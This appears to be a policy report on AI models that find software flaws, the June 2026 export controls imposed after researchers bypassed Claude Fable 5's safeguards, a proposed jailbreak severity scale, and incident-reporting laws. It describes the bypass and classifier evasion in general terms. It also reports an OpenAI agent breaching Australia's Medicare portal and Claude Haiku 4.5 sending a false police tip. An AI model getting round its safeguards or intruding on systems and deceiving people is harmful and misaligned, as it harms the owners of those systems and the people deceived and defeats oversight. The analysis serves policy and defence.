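Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious software flaw took skill and patience. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit such flaws overnight, and offered it only to organisations that would use it to repair software. In June the US government imposed export controls on two successor models after researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic handled the bypass as a bug to grade and repair, but officials considered it a leak of controlled technology. Governments and companies had tried both approaches on earlier software, with mixed results.

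### What Mythos Preview could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's skill at attacking software came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic did not train it specifically for that purpose. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

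In one test, models tried to write working attacks on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript code in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws, so the test measured how well a model could exploit known weaknesses.

Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one attempt per entry point, and the testers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, which means full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. An attacker can tolerate that low success rate if attempts are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs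 produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network.

The model also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's computer, and had a working attack by morning.

### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through a programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. The company promised up to $100 million of free use and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

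As in coordinated disclosure, the people who can repair software get a head start on those who might attack it. But a disclosed vulnerability concerns one product, so the obvious one to tell is its maker. Mythos Preview can find flaws in almost anyone's software, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and Anthropic made that decision itself in April.

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were of high or critical severity.

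Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (about 14%). Most of the reported flaws were still within the usual 90-day limit, and some repairs probably went uncounted. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds these figures suspicious. He objects that Anthropic will not release the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some evidence from outside the company is hard to reconcile with that denial. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The UK's AI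 Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both its simulated multi-stage attacks.

Schneier's complaint about the data is stronger. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public record, fewer than the number withdrawn or marked as duplicates. VulnCheck therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else has already reported, so the duplicates don't disprove the claim, but they do suggest that the model adds less to security than the raw totals imply.

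Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that disclosure has to change because of this imbalance between finding and fixing flaws. In an article that Schneier (2026) presented in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Hathaway blames decades in which software companies put speed ahead of security. Hathaway says disclosure can no longer be reactive and fragmented, and that governments, software makers and the operators of essential services should coordinate large-scale repairs and invest in automating them. This seems right for the flaws that Glasswing found. Restricting access to a model like Mythos gives people time to make repairs, but it helps only to the extent that they make them before attackers get a similar model.

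### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump adopted part of this programme on 2 June by signing an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with the voluntary help of AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would look for and confirm vulnerabilities, keep groups from duplicating searches, prioritise repairs, and help distribute them.

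Much of this copies CERT/CC's role in coordinated disclosure. The government's version has the added difficulty that the Treasury must consult, among other agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. Unlike a software maker, the NSA may prefer to leave a flaw open so that it can use it. Companies will report flaws more readily if they trust that the clearinghouse exists to get them fixed.

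The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

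This resembles the private period before a researcher publishes a flaw, but it does not pressure anyone to fix flaws, because the 30 days only limit how long the government can have sole access to the model. The period is also shorter than the 90 days that software makers usually get for a single flaw, although the trusted partners would have some more time before a general release.

The order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities to determine which ones the framework covers, and the NSA's director makes the final decision. By contrast, the software industry's vulnerability numbers and severity scores are public, and anyone can dispute them. One reason for the secrecy is that a detailed test of hacking skill could help someone train a better hacking model. But a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

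The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. This does not rule out licences under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department required one.

### From 12 June to 30 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

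On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Record called the episode the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software from the public.

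The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the export control was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company also said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

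Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders could not rule out that the concern about Fable 5 was a pretext, though this history does not prove that it was.

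On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls, allowing Anthropic to again provide Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to approved organisations, including their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

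Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted organisations through Glasswing.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. The company also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. Most of this matches the voluntary framework in the executive order, but that framework is voluntary mainly in name. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it,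 according to S&P Global (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, mainly in China, but had never sent one this broad.

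Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual support to the second ground, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country.

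It is also unclear whether the dentist would have received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

| What the government controls | What a foreign user receives | Fit with earlier export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing, because the weights stay on the company's servers | Good, but mainly affects the company's own staff |
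| Dangerous answers | Text or code | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Whatever the user asked for | Poor, because using software remotely had not usually counted as an export |

The department itself had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that the remote access bill the House passed in January 2026 suggests legislators thought the department did not yet have this power.

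The department relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague counts as exporting it to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule requires someone to release the technology. A Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or the source code.

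The government could reply that a foreign company might use enough of those answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review responds that a determined engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so a rule against it could limit or monitor heavy use without restricting the dentist.

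Rozenshtein is more favourable to the government and considers its legal framework at least plausible. He thinks the case for stopping all foreign use depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, because if they reliably blocked the dangerous answers, there would be little reason to block the rest. On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of the House had already questioned this "significant new application" of export controls in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

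Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. This made it possible to act within days, but it also meant that no other department had to consider whether cutting off the whole world was a sensible response to one report.

### A leak or a bug?

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. The safeguards were all that separated the public Fable 5 from the hacking skills of Mythos 5. On this view, a way around them amounts to sending the restricted model abroad, even though the weights had not moved.

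Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* includes an export lawyer's argument for acting on that suspicion before the technical facts are settled. A government can restore access after two weeks, but it cannot take back an attack program that a foreign intelligence service has already obtained. The argument is persuasive if the bypass might have exposed the model's most dangerous skills, but it would be much weaker if the bypass exposed only what attackers could already get elsewhere.

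Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If a Chinese model could already do it, the reported results gave Chinese intelligence nothing new. This matters even if one accepts the government's view that the bypass was a leak, because the 2018 act requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology when deciding whether to control it.

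These tests do not fully resolve the government's concern, because a method that worked on easy flaws might also work on harder ones that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no skills unique to Mythos. Independent testers could check this by trying the method on the harder flaws.

Anthropic's account of the report also changed. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it also mentioned code that exploited one of them. It still called the work routine and defensive. Yet its published rules for Fable 5 put writing exploits in a "high-risk" category that the classifiers are supposed to block. The safeguards had therefore let through something they were meant to stop, even if it did little harm in this case.

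Anthropic repaired the weakness by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also watches for repeated misuse, which should make repeated attempts riskier. The new classifier wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests than the old one did.

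When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair probably did little to limit what a user could obtain. This fits Anthropic's claim that nothing important had leaked, but makes the repair a weak reason for lifting the controls.

Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) takes this to mean that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim that in its statement. The praise for the old safeguards is more awkward for the government, because Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models' risks, and by Anthropic's account CAISI's researchers thought well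 of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the emergency.

Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first, even though it was the more dangerous model, which makes sense if the worry was a leak. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it, while Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of possible users. If the government had been worried only about a bug, it would have had no reason to take Mythos 5 away from its vetted users, because they did not depend on the safeguards that had failed.

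### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. A proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supports this argument. In June 2026 he proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile request, as Resilient Cyber recounts. If any bypass justified a recall, no useful model could stay on the market. A government therefore needs a way to tell serious bypasses from trivial ones.

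After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, written with advice from Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The score depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
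- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. For any other jailbreak, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

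The scale draws openly on CVSS, the software industry's system for scoring vulnerabilities. Its levels (none, low, medium, high and critical) have the same names as the CVSS bands in ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score*. Unlike CVSS, the new scale measures what an attacker gains, so a jailbreak can score highly without damaging the model's own system.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a component that many programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. CVSS gives it the maximum score of 10.0, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026). If someone had used a jailbreak in December 2021 to make an AI model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high because the attacker would have gained a great deal. If someone did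 the same today, the score would be CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By this standard the Amazon finding was probably CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. That result is convenient for the company that wrote the scale, but it is not unreasonable, because taking away one of several models that can do the same thing barely slows an attacker down.

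The same rule could understate the danger once several models have the same capability. Suppose four companies release models that can each disable a power station's controls when jailbroken. Assessors who compared each model with the other three would find no capability gain, so all four jailbreaks could score zero. The scale measures how much fixing one jailbreak would help, but a government also needs to know how dangerous all the available models are together. It could measure that separately, perhaps through the classified tests in the executive order.

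Adding the scores may also give the same total to two jailbreaks that need different responses. One that helps an attacker a little but is already public needs a quick fix, while one that helps experts enormously but is still secret needs great care over who learns of it.

Resilient Cyber draws further warnings from the history of CVSS. Research found that choosing which flaws to fix by their CVSS scores alone was no better than choosing at random, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. The scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and what the affected computer does. Anthropic's last two criteria partly address the first omission by estimating how soon a jailbreak could become a real attack. They don't address the second, so a jailbroken customer service chatbot could get the same score as a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

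Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because companies should not decide alone how serious their own failures are. It favours the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The article's writer is a founding member of that effort, but the argument applies to any independent body.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

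Until 1996 the US government kept strong encryption software on the same export list as weapons. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, much as they later wanted to keep Mythos's capabilities from foreign spies. Companies could usually export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made one version of its browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else.

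The 40-bit limit soon became outdated. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days. Less than two years later, a student in California broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A fixed limit on an AI model's hacking ability would also become outdated as similar skills spread to models that nobody controls. Anthropic's scale avoids this problem by comparing a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, but somebody has to keep checking what those tools can do.

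US export controls also failed to keep strong encryption in the country. Philip Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The rules did not restrict printed books, so supporters later published the program's source code on paper, carried it overseas and scanned it back into computers. Foreign programmers could write their own strong encryption anyway. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

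Controls on AI models are not necessarily futile just because controls on PGP were. PGP ran on its users' own computers, so nobody could recall it once it had left the country. Fable 5 does not run on users' computers, and Anthropic was able to shut off its models around the world within hours. The better comparison is with foreign programmers who wrote their own encryption. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity, a control on an American model might delay a foreign attacker by about half a year. The delay could be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix software flaws, but the June directive also took Mythos 5 away from them.

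The weak export versions did lasting damage to security in the United States. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many websites, including some US government sites, to fall back on the old export-grade encryption, which had remained in the software long after the rules changed. AI companies could do similar damage if they gave foreign users a model that was worse at repairing software, because Americans use software written all over the world.

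The encryption rules were at least public, so a company could prepare to comply before releasing its software. After taking over the rules in 1996, the Commerce Department specified when offering software on the internet counted as an export. A website could comply by taking precautions, such as checking that the downloading computer was in the United States or Canada. Anthropic learned that it needed to know every user's nationality only three days after it had released its models.

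In June, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Several allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in essential systems. In the 1990s, American software companies complained that export rules were driving foreign customers to foreign products. The US government's ability to switch off a model for all its allies gives them a similar reason to look for alternatives.

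### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them to spy on dissidents.

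The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The restriction on knowledge affected researchers who were trying to make software safer. To convince a company that a flaw is real, a researcher usually explains how to exploit it, and that explanation could need an export licence if the company was in another country.

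The Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing legal complications. The department abandoned its proposal, and the United States returned to negotiations. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, served on the American technical group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive work. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. The American version of the controls did not take effect until 2022.

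The directive of June 2026 made the same mistake on a larger scale. It barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have been needed to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein noted, and cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to fix their own software. The exemptions of 26 June corrected some of this in two weeks, whereas the Wassenaar states had taken four years. But the Wassenaar exemption covered any researcher reporting a flaw, while Lutnick's covered only listed organisations and so excluded, for example, a defender in Canada whose employer was not on the list.

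Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to assess the Amazon report, argues that developers cannot remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. She expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Her experience counts against controls that define dangerous tools by their capabilities, since defenders often need the same capabilities.

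Anthropic's own approach has a version of this problem. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which companies pay people to try to break into their systems, along with most work on exploits. Anthropic accepts that security professionals routinely do this work, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The Wassenaar exemptions could rely on purpose because a researcher who reports a flaw is dealing with a known company about a known product. A classifier's only input is the text of a request, which can be the same whether it comes from a criminal or a professional.

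The company therefore now relies on checking identities. In October 2026 it expanded its programme for security professionals into three levels of access, with fewer restrictions for those who qualify. It also moved Glasswing's members into one of these levels. The programme works much like a licensing system, except that a private company writes the conditions and decides who meets them.

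## Incident reporting and security rules borrowed from both fields

Outside researchers found the weakness in Claude Fable 5 that led to the June controls, but when a model misbehaves inside an AI company, officials may never learn of it unless the company tells them. Nuclear and cybersecurity regulators address the same problem by requiring companies to report certain events within hours or days. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written similar duties for AI developers. The deadlines resemble those in the older fields, but far fewer events trigger them.

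### Reporting deadlines compared

An American reactor operator must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the operator four hours to report a shutdown required by the plant's technical rules, and eight hours to report serious damage to a main safety barrier, even if nobody is hurt. The NRC requires these calls because it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The operator must also submit a written report on most of these events within 60 days.

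The main US cyber rule is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the U.S. Code, a covered organisation must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, puts the number of organisations affected at about 316,000. They don't have to comply until the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues a final rule. CISA's deadline for doing so passed in October 2025, but the rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The EU's equivalent, the NIS2 directive, covers operators of essential services such as power grids and hospitals.

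Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers: California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025); New York's RAISE Act, which took its present form in *Senate Bill 8828* (2026); and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets the deadlines, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but *The EU Code of Practice* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the code's signatories.

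| Rule | Who reports | First report due | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor events | Plant operator | 1 hour after declaring an emergency, 4 or 8 hours for most lesser events | Yes |
| CIRCIA (US) | Victim of the incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief, 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet |
| NIS2 (EU) | Victim of the incident | Warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notice within 72 | Yes, through national laws |
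| SB 53 (California) | AI developer | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | AI developer | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | From January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | AI developer | 72 hours after reasonable belief, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | From January 2027 |
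| EU Code of Practice | AI developer that signed | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025, with EU enforcement of the underlying rules since August 2026 |

Under CIRCIA and NIS2, the victim reports the attack so that the authorities can warn other likely targets before the attacker reaches them. As CISA's Chris Butera put it, "one organization's detection is another's protection". A reactor operator instead reports a fault in its own plant that endangers its neighbours. An AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers is closer to the reactor operator, since the developer has to report that its own product was the intruder.

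The closest cybersecurity precedent is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in their products, according to Taylor Wessing.

Whether AI needs such short deadlines depends on the event. If an agent is still loose on the internet, or other companies run models with the same fault, a few hours could matter. If a company discovers that a model deceived its monitors three months ago, a careful explanation is more useful than a fast one. Reactor operators provide both by telephoning first and then sending a written report. The state AI laws let developers amend their first report but do not require a second. The EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's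 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### Where the wording came from

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, much as CIRCIA's starts when the victim "reasonably believes" one has. The drafters may well have consulted CIRCIA, but the bill's statement of purposes refers to neither cybersecurity law nor nuclear power.

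California's law comes closest to acknowledging that it borrowed from other fields. Its findings refer to a report on frontier AI the governor commissioned, which looked for lessons in the early history of internet security and in the tobacco and energy industries.

Illinois borrowed mainly from the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows their definitions and thresholds. The Daily Herald reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, justified it by comparison with cars, electricity and air travel.

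The other comparisons come from lawyers describing the finished rules. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares SB 315 to state laws that require companies to disclose thefts of personal data. The law firm act legal says the European Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing resembles EU data protection law. These comparisons are useful to compliance staff, but they don't show that lawmakers reasoned from one field to the other.

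Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, officials still have not settled which incidents it covers, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects similar trouble with the term "critical safety incident" in the state AI laws. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress adopt much of those laws and then override them, so any defects in the term could soon apply nationwide.

### Two incidents the laws would probably have missed

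All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It must be one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
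- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Only the last of these incidents can occur without harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. MS Law Group lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable in Illinois but omits the condition that somebody be hurt. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the theft is itself a serious incident under the EU Code.

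In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

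The table assumes that each company discovered the event on the last day of the month it happened, and applies the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force.

| Rule | Medicare breach, discovered 30 June | False tip, discovered 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-style rule for damaged safety barriers | Due within 8 hours, if the agent got past a main control | Due within 8 hours, if the agent got past a main control |
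| CIRCIA and NIS2 | 3 July at the latest, but neither covers the Australian portal | 3 August at the latest, but no serious loss to the police's systems |
| SB 53 | 15 July, but probably does not count | 15 August, but does not count |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | 3 July, but probably does not count | 3 August, but does not count |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 July, and arguably counts as a serious cyber breach | Does not count |

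The Medicare breach caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count under the state laws only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a much larger danger. The false tip deceived the police, not Anthropic. The model involved was also a Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, so its training may have used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that make a model "frontier" in all three states. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models, but none of the three states requires it.

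The EU Code does best of the rules in the table, but under it OpenAI would have reported to the European Commission, not to Australia. Illinois officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York officials may pass them to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. A developer could therefore obey every rule in the table and still leave Australia uninformed. A duty to tell the victim would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

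The Philadelphia police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting. No AI reporting deadline addresses slow detection, because the time is counted only from when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. A company that doesn't look for incidents may therefore have none to report. If Anthropic had found the tip after two months and reported it the next day, it would have met even a 72-hour deadline.

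Nuclear regulators depend less on the operator's diligence because they post their own inspectors at each plant. The EU Code begins to address this dependence by asking developers to watch news reports, research and incident databases for signs of trouble, and to give users a way to report it.

Requiring an urgent report of every odd message an AI agent sends would repeat a mistake that nuclear regulators had to correct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no importance for safety.

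A rule on computer security at nuclear plants, reproduced by FindLaw, offers a compromise. Operators have eight hours to report behaviour that suggests someone is preparing a cyberattack. They have 24 hours to record weaknesses in their defences, but in the plant's own system for correcting faults. AI developers could likewise log every case in which an agent got past a restriction, report the serious ones, and let inspectors read the rest.

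### How reactor operators learn from near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they realised their mistake after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but no clear warning reached the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later another valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had been running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

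A calculation shows why near misses are valuable. Suppose a system faces 10,000 dangerous situations a year and has three barriers, each of which fails independently 1 time in 100.

accidents per year = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one a century

cases per year in which only the last barrier holds = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 1

A regulator that receives reports of failed barriers as well as accidents gets a report every year, rather than one in a hundred years, and has time to act on it. The state AI laws mostly require reports only of accidents.

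American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant, watches the staff at work, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives have heard them read out in front of their peers. INPO's staff also study faults reported across the industry and recommend changes, and the next team to visit checks whether the plant has made them.

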